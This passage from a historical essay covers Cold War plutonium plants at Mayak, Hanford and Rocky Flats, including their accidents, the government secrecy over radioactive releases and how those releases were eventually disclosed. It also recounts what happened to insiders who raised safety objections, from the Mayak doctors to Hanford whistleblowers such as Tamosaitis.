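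The Soviet record shows nearly twice as many accidents in processing plants and more than twice as many deaths. The totals are hard to compare because the two industries handled different amounts of material, and the count includes only accidents that someone noticed, reported and kept a record of. Managers learned of the 1953 accident because a man fell ill. Near Tomsk in July 1961, a small burst failed to set off the criticality alarm, and a radiation officer let work resume. A larger burst injured an operator less than three hours later. Weak bursts could easily have passed unnoticed before Mayak had alarms, so the Soviet figure for the 1950s is best treated as a minimum.

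### The explosion at Hanford in 1976

Chemicals could also injure workers without a chain reaction, as the much larger explosion of a waste tank at Mayak had shown in 1957. In August 1976 Harold McCluskey, a 64-year-old operator at Hanford, was restarting equipment that had been idle for four months because of a strike. The equipment recovered americium, a radioactive metal that builds up in plutonium. According to Weapons Complex Monitor, resin inside a column had degraded and reacted with nitric acid. The column exploded and sprayed his face and neck with acid, glass and americium.

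McMurray reports in *1976 Hanford Americium Exposure Incident* that the column held about 100 grams of americium and that between 1 and 5 curies landed on McCluskey and his clothes. Doctors gave him a drug that binds americium and helps the body excrete it. *The 1976 Hanford Americium Accident* describes how he spent three months in a special decontamination facility and moved home gradually over the next two months. Eleven years after the explosion, he died at 76 of cardiovascular disease (Carbaugh, 2016), a common cause of death at that age.

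The arms race had little to do with this accident, since the americium was for possible industrial and other uses. The long shutdown was a more direct cause. A 1961 criticality accident at a fuel plant in Idaho also followed a long shutdown. It happened on the fifth day of work after nearly a year's stoppage, and investigators blamed unfamiliar equipment in poor condition.

### The Rocky Flats fires

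The Rocky Flats plant began making plutonium cores for nuclear weapons in 1953. Dow Chemical ran it for the AEC on a windy plateau about 25 kilometers northwest of Denver, according to Wikipedia's *Rocky Flats Plant*. Small pieces of plutonium can catch fire on their own in air. On September 11, 1957, this happened in a glovebox, a sealed cabinet that workers reach into through built-in gloves. The fire spread through the plastic windows and burned the filters that cleaned the building's exhaust, so smoke carried plutonium outside.

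A second fire, on May 11, 1969, spread through a long line of connected gloveboxes and was one of the country's costliest industrial fires up to that time. Most of the filters held, and commonly cited estimates put the release at less than a tenth of a curie of plutonium, compared with 11 to 36 curies in 1957.

The public learned little about the first fire. *Bombs Away*, a history published by the Denver newspaper Westword, describes the plant's activities in the 1950s and 1960s as largely secret. The second fire was too big to hide, and activists began pressing for information. Edward Martell and Stewart Poet, scientists who did not work for the AEC, found plutonium from the plant in soil they collected outside the fence.

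Two AEC scientists, Philip Krey and Edward Hardy, then took their own samples. Their 1970 map confirmed the contamination but showed that the 1969 fire had not caused it. The highest readings pointed to a yard where the plant had stored drums of oil contaminated with plutonium. The drums had corroded and leaked about 19,000 liters, and wind had carried the contaminated soil east, partly while crews were removing the drums and covering the ground. The plant estimated that the leaked oil had contained 5.3 curies. Krey and Hardy's samples implied about 11 curies, of which 8.6 were still on the site.

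Krey later published a wider map, based on 25 samples, that traced the plant's plutonium across Denver until it could no longer be distinguished from the background level. Soil measurements do not show how much plutonium people inhaled, and Colorado's health department did not study public exposure from the two fires until the 1990s, according to Colorado Virtual Library. A cleanup ended in 2005, and the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) reports that the average plutonium level in the soil is now significantly below the goals that state and federal regulators set.

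## How were the harms kept secret, and how did they come out?

Officials hid what the plants were doing partly to protect weapons information and partly to avoid lawsuits, public alarm and damage to reputations. The American officials' reasons are fairly easy to separate because they wrote many of them down. In both countries, the worst releases stayed secret for about 40 years.

### Protecting weapons information

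Contamination can reveal how much plutonium a plant makes. The US Air Force staged the Green Run hoping to measure Soviet output from stack gases, and Soviet analysts could have used Hanford's iodine records similarly. This was a good reason to keep those records secret in 1949 but a poor one by the 1980s.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about producing plutonium "born secret," meaning it was secret until the AEC decided otherwise. But the law also directed the AEC not to protect information harmless to national security, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Improving the Presumptive Disability Decision-Making Process for Veterans* (2008), which reprints part of ACHRE's report. In November 1945, a committee of scientists advising General Groves had already recommended immediately releasing all medical and health studies that contained no military secrets.

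In October 1947 AEC staff explained that they were holding back medical papers that included nuclear data on heavy elements or cited secret technical reports. Authors could probably have cut such details from many of these papers.

An older Army rule let officials withhold much more information. From 1936, officers could mark a document Confidential if its release might hurt the "prestige of the Nation, an individual, or any governmental activity," even if it posed no danger to national security. The Manhattan Project followed the Army's rules, and the AEC continued the practice.

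### Avoiding lawsuits and alarm

In the 1940s doctors working for the bomb project injected plutonium into hospital patients to find out how the body excretes it. Hymer Friedell, who had been the project's deputy medical director, recommended in December 1946 that the government release a report on two of these patients, because it contained no protected information. The new AEC overruled him. One of its declassification officers wrote that the report could expose the experimenters and the government to "a devastating lawsuit," according to ACHRE.

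In April 1947 Colonel O. G. Haywood made this a general instruction, telling staff to classify as secret any document on human experiments that "might have adverse effect on public opinion or result in legal suits." Reviewers at first applied the instruction even to routine checks on plant workers and to accidental plutonium exposures. A month later another colonel narrowed it to cases where someone had deliberately put material into a person's body, so the instruction did not make every worker's health record secret.

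In September 1947 Albert Holland, the AEC's acting medical adviser, proposed going further by classifying all documents that gave information about known medical or public health hazards. Under his proposal, medical research could be unclassified only if it would not lead to claims against the AEC or cause "mass hysteria" among employees or the public. This was only a proposal, but until at least April 1949 the AEC's public relations staff and Insurance Branch did review medical reports for such risks before release.

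The reviewers did not object to every report. In February 1948 the Insurance Branch warned that one on radiation and metals "might arouse some claim consciousness" among former employees, but it could not predict that publication would unjustifiably harm the AEC. The reviewers were more worried about a study suggesting that exposure limits for government employees had been too lax, which officials expected to have "a shattering effect on the morale of the employees," according to Deseret News' *Fear of suits bad publicity fueled secrecy* (1994). Other documents showed that government doctors at Oak Ridge had not told workers about illnesses that radiation had probably caused.

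The AEC even used a rule meant to protect patients as a reason for secrecy. In 1947 its general manager, Carroll Wilson, required that experiments offer patients some hope of benefit and that patients give written informed consent. The AEC would release reports only on experiments that had met these conditions. None of the seventeen plutonium injections given before Wilson's letters had met them, so they had to stay secret. A fuller report on the injections, approved in 1950 for limited circulation, became a basis for plutonium safety procedures throughout the industry, but the public could not get it until 1971.

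An executive order of 1951 restricted classification to matters of national security. ACHRE found that officials afterward sometimes told researchers that information was not classified but that they should still keep it from the press. In 1955 Willard Libby, the AEC's acting chairman, told Congress that a survey of radioactivity in the Pacific was secret partly to avoid reviving Japanese fears about contaminated fish, and also because the results could reveal weapons information. The concern about weapons information may well have been valid.

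These documents mostly concern medical research, so they are weaker evidence about the releases from the plants. ACHRE concluded that the government concealed environmental releases partly for national security and partly for other reasons. Hanford's handling of the contaminated fish fits this conclusion, since officials there worried about both public relations and revealing plutonium output.

Career protection is the hardest motive to document because few people put it in writing. In 1947 Andrew Dowdy, at the University of Rochester, asked for advance notice before any release of its part of the plutonium study, to protect the doctor responsible from "any possible legal entanglements." At Mayak, the engineer who altered a plutonium log in 1960 was presumably protecting himself. Secrecy made the alteration easier, since no outsider could inspect the log.

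### Need to know

Secrecy also kept information from people inside the plants. Under the need-to-know rule, whoever holds a secret document decides whether a colleague needs it for work. The Institute of Medicine explains that neither a security clearance nor high rank gives anyone a right to see it.

The need-to-know rule limits what any one spy can steal, but protecting a plutonium plant's workers and neighbors required someone to combine facts from different jobs. Reactor staff knew how long the fuel had cooled, operators at the separation plant knew how much they had dissolved, and doctors saw the blood counts.

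Secrecy often kept information from doctors. Those at the Urals clinic studied the villagers for decades without knowing that Mayak had also released iodine. In the United States, George LeRoy, a medical school dean who advised the AEC on bomb tests, told senators in 1955 that a considerable amount of information had still not reached the medical profession.

The AEC gave its staff, including managers deciding what to publish, only the parts of its declassification guide that they needed for their work. It kept the first three editions secret until 1995. Researchers who wanted to publish a health study could not look up all the rules that applied to it.

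Among engineers and operators, the effects of secrecy are harder to separate from those of haste and neglect. The two Mayak operators who did not recognize a chain reaction in 1953 had received no training in criticality, and there is no sign that this was for security reasons. At Hanford, Parker's staff had an unusually broad view because the same section monitored workers, stacks and farms. They still missed the importance of milk, a gap in the science of the time that outside scientists might have filled sooner if they had been able to see Hanford's measurements.

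Production workers were usually told the least. In 1989, Senate committee staff examined the AEC's expansion between 1947 and 1954. The committee's chairman, John Glenn, said their findings showed that the weapons program had exposed large numbers of workers to potentially dangerous risks "but did nothing to warn them," according to The Harvard Crimson's *US failed to reveal radiation hazards* (1989).

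### Secrecy in the Urals

Soviet officials had much less to fear from courts or newspapers. People cleared for secret work had to promise in writing not to disclose it, and censors controlled what scientists could publish. The Urals clinic's doctors had disguised radiation sickness as "ABC" in villagers' records, so a doctor elsewhere who read them would have had no reason to suspect radiation, and the patient could not have told him.

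In 1958 one of geneticist Zhores Medvedev's old professors invited him to join a secret institute studying the effects of radioactivity near Mayak. Medvedev refused because he would have been barred from publishing. Some of his former colleagues accepted, and their names disappeared from scientific journals until the late 1960s, according to Patterson's (1979) review of Medvedev's book *Nuclear Disaster in the Urals*.

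### How the 1957 explosion became known

By 1976 Medvedev was living in exile in London. His article for the British magazine *New Scientist*, *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976), mentioned the explosion mainly to explain why Soviet nuclear physicists had sided with geneticists against the government. He had no idea that Western experts didn't know about it.

He was right that stored waste had exploded and contaminated a large area, but he got several things wrong. He dated the explosion to 1958 and blamed nuclear reactions in buried waste, when a tank had exploded chemically in September 1957. He also wrote that hundreds of people had died, which the medical examinations of the nearest villagers do not support.

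A few days later Sir John Hill, the chairman of the United Kingdom Atomic Energy Authority, told a reporter who asked about the story that it was "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination." In December Lev Tumerman, another Soviet émigré, supported Medvedev with an eyewitness account in a letter to the *Jerusalem Post*.

Medvedev then looked for evidence in Soviet scientific journals. After censorship eased in the late 1960s, biologists had published papers on lakes, soil, animals and forests contaminated by supposed experiments in unnamed places. He argued that no responsible scientist would contaminate so much land and water on purpose. One of the supposed experiments had killed whole stands of mature trees, and the damage was worse on the windward side, as expected if a radioactive cloud had blown in. He also found clues that the site was near Mayak. Soviet scientists had presented some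 of this research in Geneva in 1971, at a conference session chaired by John Hill, and nobody had asked a question about it.

American nuclear officials were skeptical as well. Harold Agnew, the director of Los Alamos, and the physicist Edward Teller challenged Medvedev to produce "concrete evidence," but as an exile he could not get official records. Stanley Auerbach and his colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory also published a report disputing Medvedev's conclusions.

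But Auerbach changed his mind. He, John Trabalka and Dean Eyman independently studied the Soviet literature and concluded in *Science* that a major airborne release had occurred near the town of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. This was strong support for Medvedev because it came from former critics, and their date was only a few months off.

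In 1982 a group at Los Alamos still concluded that "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor," was more likely than a disaster, as Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) recounts. The group was right to doubt the reports of hundreds of deaths and to suspect years of careless waste handling, but wrong about the explosion. The Department of Energy had requested the study, and the American nuclear industry had its own waste to store. Officials in both Western countries therefore had an interest in doubting Medvedev, though his mistakes also gave them honest reasons for doubt.

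#### What the CIA knew

The CIA had been collecting reports about the area for years. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, a newspaper story from November 1977, describes documents the agency had released by then. According to a February 1961 report, people near Kyshtym generally knew of an unusually high number of cancer cases. Another informant described an explosion that shook the ground and covered leaves with red dust. The documents date this explosion three years after the first, but the account may be a misdated description of the same one.

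The CIA therefore had strong hints of an accident well before Medvedev's article, and it did not share them with the public. Its analysts may not have understood what had happened. Medvedev pointed out that the CIA documents he reproduced in his book contradicted one another and that censors had removed much of the useful detail. The documents alone also do not show that the agency was trying to shield the American nuclear industry, since intelligence agencies have ordinary reasons to protect their informants.

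The Soviet government finally admitted the explosion in 1989, three years after Chernobyl, under Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of openness. Many more records became available after the Soviet Union collapsed, and they confirmed the core of Medvedev's account.

### The Hanford documents

At Hanford, the secrecy began to break down after the Reagan administration restarted PUREX, a plutonium separation plant, in 1983. The next year a worker there phoned Karen Dorn Steele, a reporter in Spokane, to warn of a possible explosion. Steele tells the story in The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. While following the tip, she obtained documents showing that the FBI had investigated 40 kilograms of missing plutonium. Local officials called her newspaper unpatriotic, but a month later Hanford gave the press its first tour of the plant.

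Steele's articles brought letters and calls from people who lived near Hanford. In 1985 Tom Bailie, the farmer who later spoke to ACHRE about a "death mile," introduced her to a couple who were marking cancers and early heart attacks on a map. The map couldn't show what caused the illnesses, but it gave her a reason to ask what the plant had released. Hanford's top radiological safety officer told her that the Energy Department had done no studies outside the site and "wouldn't expect to see anything."

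Steele's newspaper, the Environmental Policy Institute in Washington, and the Hanford Education Action League (HEAL), a citizens' group in Spokane, requested the old monitoring reports under the Freedom of Information Act. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Environmental Studies*, Steele recalls the government arguing in court that the papers might reveal the secret of the bomb. The requesters replied that they wanted to know about releases and accidents, not bomb design. About six months later the department gave in.

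On February 27, 1986, it released 19,000 pages, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*. Steele and several HEAL members read them. Tim Connor of HEAL noticed a map in a December 1949 monitoring report that showed a huge plume of iodine over Richland, Walla Walla and Spokane. The iodine came from the Green Run. Steele's newspaper added up the plant's iodine releases and got nearly a million curies, about a third more than the later reconstruction estimated.

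The rest of the Green Run story came out slowly. The Energy Department released most of the test report in 1989, and the Air Force declassified more of it in 1991. One of the new passages mentioned "previous tests," so HEAL requested the document on those tests and received most of it in 1992, according to Nuclear Monitor's *New documents reveal story behind green run* (1992). That document also described iodine releases at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. People could read it in Washington State, but the Energy Department's Oak Ridge office refused to release it locally.

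Some information may never come out. Documents declassified in 1987 indicate that the Army deliberately released several hundred curies of iodine at Hanford in December 1944 to test its instruments. The detailed records of where the iodine went have been lost or destroyed.

James Watkins, who became energy secretary in 1989, argued in a memo for continued secrecy, writing that disclosing nuclear mishaps would mean "the effective curtailment" of weapons production. The older fear of lawsuits also proved realistic. Thousands of downwinders sued Hanford's contractors in a case that ended in 2015 with modest settlements for some of them. Taxpayers covered about $100 million of the contractors' legal bills.

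Watkins's successor, Hazel O'Leary, took the opposite view. On December 7, 1993, she announced an Openness Initiative "to lift the veil of Cold War secrecy," and her department began re-examining its classification rules, according to the National Research Council's *A Review of the Department of Energy Classification* (1995). News reports about the plutonium injections and other human experiments appeared around the same time. President Clinton then set up ACHRE, whose researchers uncovered the 1947 AEC memos.

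ACHRE concluded that the radiation had probably done less harm than the secrecy and later dishonesty, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995). This is plausible for the experiments and deliberate releases the committee studied, but it would not fit Mayak well, where radiation killed many people.

### How long disclosure took

| Event | Date | How it came out | Delay in years |
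|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine releases | from December 1944 | Hanford documents, 1986 | 41 |
| Army iodine test at Hanford | December 1944 | Declassified documents, 1987 | 43 |
| AEC memos on lawsuits and publicity | 1947 | ACHRE documents, 1994 | 47 |
| Green Run | December 1949 | Hanford documents, 1986 | 36 |
| AEC report on plutonium injections | 1950 | Available on request, 1971 | 21 |
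| Waste discharges into the Techa | from 1949 | Soviet disclosures, 1989 | 40 |
| Mayak's iodine releases | from 1949 | Reports to the Urals clinic's doctors, 1993 | 44 |
| Radiation sickness diagnoses in Techa villages | from 1952 | Scientific articles, 1990 | 38 |
| Urals explosion | September 1957 | Medvedev's article, 1976 | 19 |
| Urals explosion | September 1957 | Soviet admission, 1989 | 32 |

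Disclosure took about as long in the United States as in the Soviet Union, even though Americans had a free press and independent courts. Congress had passed the Freedom of Information Act in 1966, but the law was little help to people who did not know what to ask for. The requests that opened Hanford's files came only because a worker gave a tip and a few farming families were suspicious.

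## What happened to insiders who objected?

When doctors at Mayak asked managers to move overexposed workers to jobs with less radiation, the managers often agreed, and two of those doctors later won the Lenin Prize. The best-known American objectors usually lost their staff, their funding or their jobs. Several of them were right about the hazard, though seldom in every detail.

### The doctors at Mayak

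The government sent Angelina Guskova, a 25-year-old neurologist, to the plant in 1949. She joined a research group under Grigory Baisogolov, a blood specialist, and together they described chronic radiation sickness. They objected to particular workers staying in their jobs, but did so in secret, through the plant's own medical service.

The plant lost trained operators as a result. Okladnikova and colleagues count more than 1,800 occupational diseases caused by radiation in the first decade. Metlyaeva, Borisevich and colleagues (2025) report in *Angelina Konstantinovna Guskova*, a centenary book from Guskova's former institute, that about 18,000 people started work at Mayak between 1948 and 1958. The plant was therefore hiring about ten people for each case of illness, so it could replace the sick workers it moved. A demand to slow the reactors or cool the fuel longer would have delayed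 the bomb, and accounts of the two doctors' careers mention no such demand.

Some workers did not want to leave. The early symptoms, nausea and headaches, alarmed nobody. In Efimova (2024), *Angelina Konstantinovna Guskova*, a journal article for the same centenary, Guskova recalls how hard it was to tell someone that a well-paid job with an easy schedule was harming him. The doctors also had to disguise the diagnosis in workers' records, as the Urals clinic did in the Techa villagers' records.

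Other staff hid their exposure. Glen Reeves, who wrote the foreword to the report by Kossenko and colleagues, met Soviet scientists who admitted leaving their dosimeters at home when they expected high readings. He also heard of "administrative" doses, where someone replaced a high reading with a figure at or just below the limit. Blood tests gave the doctors evidence that did not depend on these records.

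Moving exposed people to "clean conditions" helped. In *Temporal changes of peripheral blood parameters in patients with chronic radiation sickness*, Baisogolov followed patients who had mostly received more than about 2 grays. After the move, half gradually recovered normal blood counts and another two-fifths improved. A tenth stayed the same, and a few got worse, mostly with acute leukemia. Metlyaeva and colleagues credit Guskova's work with restoring the health of 88% of several thousand exposed people. That is close to the 90% or so of Baisogolov's patients who recovered or improved, so it may include people who improved without fully recovering.

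The remedy came only after patients had received large doses. Decades later, about one in ten still had underactive bone marrow. Okladnikova and colleagues found it in 32% of those who had received more than 2 grays in a single year.

In April 1953 the two doctors made their case to a minister and to Kurchatov, and a research institute for radiation sickness opened at the plant the next month. The annual dose limit for workers fell from 300 to 150 millisieverts the same year. The doctors' findings may have helped lower the limit, but managers also had more experience and better equipment by then.

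Guskova moved to Moscow in 1957 and later ran the clinic that treated the worst-injured Chernobyl workers, but officials controlled what she could publish. She and Baisogolov published a textbook on radiation sickness in 1971, but only after agreeing to keep figures from their own patients to a minimum. In 1982 the health ministry did not support a manual she and her colleagues wanted to write on treating victims of nuclear accidents. In May 1986, days after Chernobyl, the authorities hurriedly printed 500 copies of the unpublished section on peacetime accidents.

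### Gofman and Tamplin

John Gofman, a physician and nuclear chemist, led the biomedical division that the AEC created at its Livermore weapons laboratory in 1963. In 1969 the AEC wanted an answer to the physicist Ernest Sternglass, who claimed that fallout from bomb tests had killed some 400,000 American infants. Gofman's colleague Arthur Tamplin calculated that the number was at most about 4,000. AEC officials welcomed the rebuttal but wanted Tamplin to publish his own estimate separately, in a specialist journal, which he refused to do.

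That October the two men told a conference of engineers in San Francisco that the government's radiation limit for the public was too high. It allowed an average of 1.7 millisieverts a year, not counting medical and natural radiation. They estimated that if everyone received that much, it would eventually cause about 16,000 extra cases of cancer and leukemia a year. They soon raised the estimate to 32,000 deaths a year and asked the government to cut the limit to a tenth.

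Their first figure holds up well. Radiation protection agencies now assume a risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert, and the United States had about 200 million people:

200,000,000 × 0.0017 × 0.05 = 17,000 deaths a year

The AEC replied, correctly, that nuclear plants exposed the public to far less radiation than the limit allowed. The industry could therefore have met a lower limit at little cost. But the AEC was promoting nuclear power and stood to lose public confidence in it.

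Gofman and Tamplin took their argument to Senate hearings, the press and popular books. Livermore took away most of Tamplin's staff in 1970 and denied that this was a reprisal. The AEC later withdrew funding for Gofman's research on chromosomes and cancer, and he returned to the University of California at Berkeley in 1973. Tamplin left for an environmental group.

Gofman and Tamplin largely won the argument about the limit. In 1971 the AEC proposed that power reactors should expose the people living nearest to them to no more than about 0.05 millisieverts a year. A National Academy of Sciences committee concluded in 1972 that the existing limit was unnecessarily high, and estimated that exposing everyone to that level would cause 3,000 to 15,000 cancer deaths a year. The AEC denied that its proposal was a response to Gofman and Tamplin. Others, including the State of Minnesota, had also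 pressed for tighter rules, so the two were not solely responsible for the change.

### The Hanford mortality study

In 1964 the AEC hired Thomas Mancuso, an expert on occupational disease at the University of Pittsburgh, to find out whether its workers were dying early. In 1974 Samuel Milham, of Washington State's health department, found that cancer accounted for a higher share of deaths among Hanford workers than he expected. AEC officials asked Mancuso to endorse a statement disputing the finding. He declined because his own data were incomplete.

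The agency that took over the AEC's research ended Mancuso's contract in July 1977 and gave the work to organizations that already ran government laboratories. An official cited Mancuso's approaching retirement, but he was 65 and his university did not require him to retire until 70. Congress held hearings on the decision in 1978. Mancuso's findings could have supported compensation claims and stricter dose limits, though they would not have stopped any reactors.

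By then he had brought in Alice Stewart, a British epidemiologist who had discovered that X-raying pregnant women raises their children's risk of cancer, and her statistician George Kneale. The three published a paper in *Health Physics* in late 1977. They compared the badge doses of workers who had died of cancer with those of workers who had died of other causes, and concluded that radiation had caused roughly one in twenty of the cancer deaths. Because most Hanford workers had received low doses, this implied a risk per unit of dose perhaps ten times higher than official estimates.

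Other scientists found serious problems with this method. Older people are more likely to die of cancer, and those who worked longer have had more time to accumulate a dose. Unless researchers compare people of similar age who worked in the same period, they can mistake these differences for an effect of radiation. In 1979 George Hutchison and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found a convincing link only for two uncommon cancers, multiple myeloma and pancreatic cancer. Ethel Gilbert and Sidney Marks, who worked at Hanford's laboratory, reached a similar result in their own analysis. Marks was not a neutral judge, because he had handled Mancuso's contract as a government official, but Hutchison's group had no such tie.

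Later evidence supports a middle position. Richardson and colleagues (2023) studied about 310,000 nuclear workers in France, Britain and the United States, including Hanford's, and found that the death rate from solid cancers rose by 52% per gray. That effect is much smaller than Stewart's analysis implied, but the study confirms that doses received slowly at work can cause cancer. The officials who ended Mancuso's contract were already planning to do so in 1975, when they could not have known that his final analysis would be flawed.

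### Karl Morgan

Karl Morgan was the objector with the most standing in his profession. He ran health physics at Oak Ridge National Laboratory for almost three decades and was the first president of the Health Physics Society. In 1971 he wrote a conference paper criticizing the AEC's favored new reactor, a breeder that would make and burn large amounts of plutonium. He preferred a design that Oak Ridge had developed. By his account, laboratory managers destroyed 200 copies of the paper that had already been sent to Germany and made him present a milder version.

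The laboratory depended on AEC funding, and the breeder was the AEC's top priority for civilian power. Morgan's advice would have redirected billions of dollars without interrupting weapons production. Congress stopped funding the main breeder project in 1983, mostly because of its cost and the danger of spreading plutonium.

Morgan retired from Oak Ridge in 1972, at 65, and moved to Georgia Tech. That was a normal retirement age, so the censored paper is better evidence of punishment than his departure. He then began testifying for people who sued over radiation, including the family of Karen Silkwood, who had worked at a plutonium fuel plant in Oklahoma. Many former colleagues shunned him for it. Some criticism addressed the substance of his testimony. In 1984 a federal judge in Kansas flatly rejected his evidence, and Gofman's, in a case about aircraft dials painted with radium.

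### Stone, Ruud and Bricker

James Stone was an engineer for Rockwell, which ran Rocky Flats after Dow. In 1982 he reviewed a plan to mix contaminated sludge with cement and cast it into blocks called pondcrete. He told his managers that the pipes would not remove the sludge properly and that the blocks would fall apart. A redesign would have delayed a waste project rather than the production of bomb cores. Rockwell went ahead with the plan and laid him off in March 1986.

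Stone went to the FBI in 1987 with thousands of pages of documents. Two years later federal agents raided the plant, which stopped making plutonium cores that year and never resumed. Rockwell pleaded guilty to environmental crimes in 1992 and paid $18.5 million. In a separate case, a jury found that Rockwell had made false claims to the government about the pondcrete, and it had to repay about $4.2 million. Stone expected a share under a law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government.

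The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that Stone would get nothing. He had correctly predicted that the blocks would turn soft, but he was wrong about the cause. They turned soft because a foreman used too little cement after Stone left, so Stone had no direct knowledge of the fraud that the jury found.

Casey Ruud was an auditor at Hanford for Rockwell, the company that ran its plutonium plants. In 1985 and 1986 he reported poor control of plutonium and violations of criticality rules. He recommended stopping work, which would have cost more than any other request in these cases, and his managers did not act on it. The *Seattle Times* obtained his audits and published their findings in October 1986. That month Hanford shut down both of its main plutonium plants after another breach of the criticality rules. Ruud testified to Congress in 1987. Westinghouse, which had replaced Rockwell, laid him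 off in early 1988, and his complaint to the Labor Department went on for years. He later worked on Hanford's problems again as a state employee.

Ed Bricker, an operator at one of the same plants, complained to his managers about unsafe handling of plutonium and poorly maintained equipment, then took his complaints to congressional staff. Fixing the problems would have required repairs and slowed work. The contractor's security staff secretly investigated him as a "mole," and he eventually left Hanford and sued. The 1986 shutdown dealt with some of the practices both men had criticized, but it is hard to say how much Bricker contributed.

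### Walter Tamosaitis

Hanford had stopped making plutonium by the time Walter Tamosaitis objected, so the arms race was no longer a reason to hurry. He led research for URS, a subcontractor on the plant meant to turn Hanford's tank waste into glass. The design used jets of air to keep waste moving inside sealed vessels that no one could enter for repairs. If the mixing was too weak, plutonium could settle at the bottom and start a chain reaction, or hydrogen could build up and explode.

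Bechtel, the main contractor, stood to earn about $5 million by declaring the mixing problem solved by the end of June 2010. Tamosaitis thought it was still unsolved. On July 1 he brought a list of nearly 50 concerns to a meeting, and the next day he lost his place on the project. URS moved him to a basement office in another building, with little to do. He wrote to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body, only after that. The board investigated and found a flawed safety culture.

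In 2012, the Energy Department halted much of the work on the building that contained the vessels, and it later paid for full-scale mixing tests. The building is still unfinished. Hanford finally began making glass from tank waste in October 2025, using a route that bypasses the building.

URS laid Tamosaitis off in 2013, after 44 years with the company and its predecessors. A judge had dismissed his lawsuit, but an appeals court revived it in 2014 and said he could take his case to a jury. The company settled in 2015 for $4.1 million without admitting fault.

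### The 2016 audit

Congress extended federal whistleblower protection to contractor employees at the weapons plants in 1992. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2016) examined how well the department protected these workers, using 87 case files and interviews with officials at ten of the largest sites. It found that the department had issued only two violation notices to contractors for unlawful retaliation in 20 years. In 2013 the department decided that it lacked the authority to enforce part of its policy against retaliation over nuclear safety, although it had enforced that part before.

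The department's complaint process required workers to file motions and argue before an administrative judge, which is difficult without a lawyer. In one case officials dismissed a complaint as too vague, then rejected the worker's appeal because they treated the added details as a new version of events. GAO also heard of a contractor that allegedly fired a woman for cooperating with the audit. One employee told the auditors, "They will make an example of anyone who challenges them," according to *GAO Report Confirms DOE has Failed to Protect Whistleblowers*, an article by the watchdog group POGO.

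Independent reviews had found problems with how freely staff could speak, while many contractors had rated their own workplaces as more open than they were. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* reports that Diane LoFaro, who helped lead the audit, objected to letting contractors assess themselves. The department had been drafting stronger rules since 2008.

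Some of those rules took effect in January 2017, when the department gained clear authority to fine contractors for retaliation related to nuclear safety. But Iowa senator Grassley (2024) complained in a letter to the energy secretary that three of GAO's six recommendations were still open after nearly eight years.

GAO now counts four of its six recommendations as implemented. One of the four asked the department to spell out what it would do to contractors whose staff were afraid to speak up. The department revised its safety policy in 2018, but as of 2023 GAO still held that the new text did not define those steps. GAO has since accepted that the same revision defines them "broadly." It closed another recommendation, on evaluating a new complaint process, although the department had not completed the work. The last, for independent checks on whether workers feel free to raise concerns,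 is still partly open.

Hanford Challenge (2016), a group that represents whistleblowers, thought the recommendations relied too much on the department reforming itself. Its director, Tom Carpenter, wanted Congress to add punitive damages and let workers go straight to a federal jury. The Tamosaitis settlement gives his proposal some support, because the company paid only after a court had allowed a jury trial.

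### Why some objectors fared better

| Insider | Cost of the remedy to the program | Where the objection went | Effect on the hazard | What happened to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guskova and Baisogolov | Replacing sick operators | Plant medical service | Exposure ended for many patients | Promotion and a state prize |
| Gofman and Tamplin | Small, but bad publicity | Conference, Congress, press | Stricter reactor rules | Lost staff and funding; both left |
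| Mancuso | None directly | Refusal to sign a statement, then a journal | No immediate effect | Lost his contract |
| Morgan | A change of reactor program | Conference paper | Breeder canceled later for other reasons | Censored, later shunned |
| Stone | Redesign of a waste process | Managers, later the FBI | None until the blocks failed | Laid off; no reward |
| Ruud | Stopping two plants | Official audits, press, Congress | Both plants shut down | Laid off |
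| Bricker | Repairs and slower work | Managers, Congress | Partly addressed by the 1986 shutdown | Investigated; left |
| Tamosaitis | A missed deadline and a $5 million fee | Managers, then a federal board | Work halted for testing | Removed, laid off, paid $4.1 million |

Disruption to production does not explain well which objectors were punished. Gofman, Tamplin and Mancuso asked for little that would have slowed production, yet all three lost their positions or funding. The Mayak doctors won prizes even though they took trained staff away from the most urgent project in the Soviet Union.

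Publicity better explains what happened to insiders who objected, but Stone and Tamosaitis had complained only internally when their employers acted against them. Rockwell may have had other reasons to lay Stone off. In Tamosaitis's case, the timing leaves little doubt that his complaints were the reason.

Legal protection helped objectors mainly afterward. Gofman and Mancuso had no whistleblower law to protect them. Tamosaitis had one and received millions of dollars, but the law did not keep him on the project. Ruud lost his job even though he was an official auditor whose duties included reporting violations.

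What happened to objectors is better explained by whether managers could accept the objection without contradicting something they had told outsiders. Guskova could move a worker without anyone admitting that the plant was dangerous. At Hanford, Herbert Parker helped get filters installed, and he put his reservations about the Green Run in a secret report. But Mancuso would not help the AEC deny that its workers had a cancer problem, and Tamosaitis disputed a claim that was about to earn Bechtel a fee. This fits most of the cases, though Bricker's is less clear because his early complaints were about everyday practices.

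Soviet insiders had no comparable way to go public. Zhores Medvedev published his account of the 1957 explosion only from exile. Guskova's success is therefore weak evidence of what would have happened to a Mayak doctor who went to a newspaper.

### The objections nobody heard about

These cases are a poor guide to how often managers punished dissent, because people become famous as whistleblowers mainly when something goes wrong. Suppose staff at a plant raise 1,000 safety objections. Managers accept 900, ignore 90 and punish the 10 people who raised the rest, five of whom go to the press. A historian who relies on newspapers and court records will find five objections and five punishments, although the true rate of punishment was 1%. The same five cases could come from a plant where 50 people objected, managers punished 10 of them and thousands of others kept quiet.

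Successful objections often leave little record. William Mobley, a manager on duty at Hanford during the Green Run, wrote that he shut the plant down when the gas proved about three times as radioactive as expected. He could not reach his supervisors, so he decided alone and told workers to shower and change. Parshley found the story in an unpublished memoir that Mobley left to his children (*Cold War, Hot Mess*, 2021).

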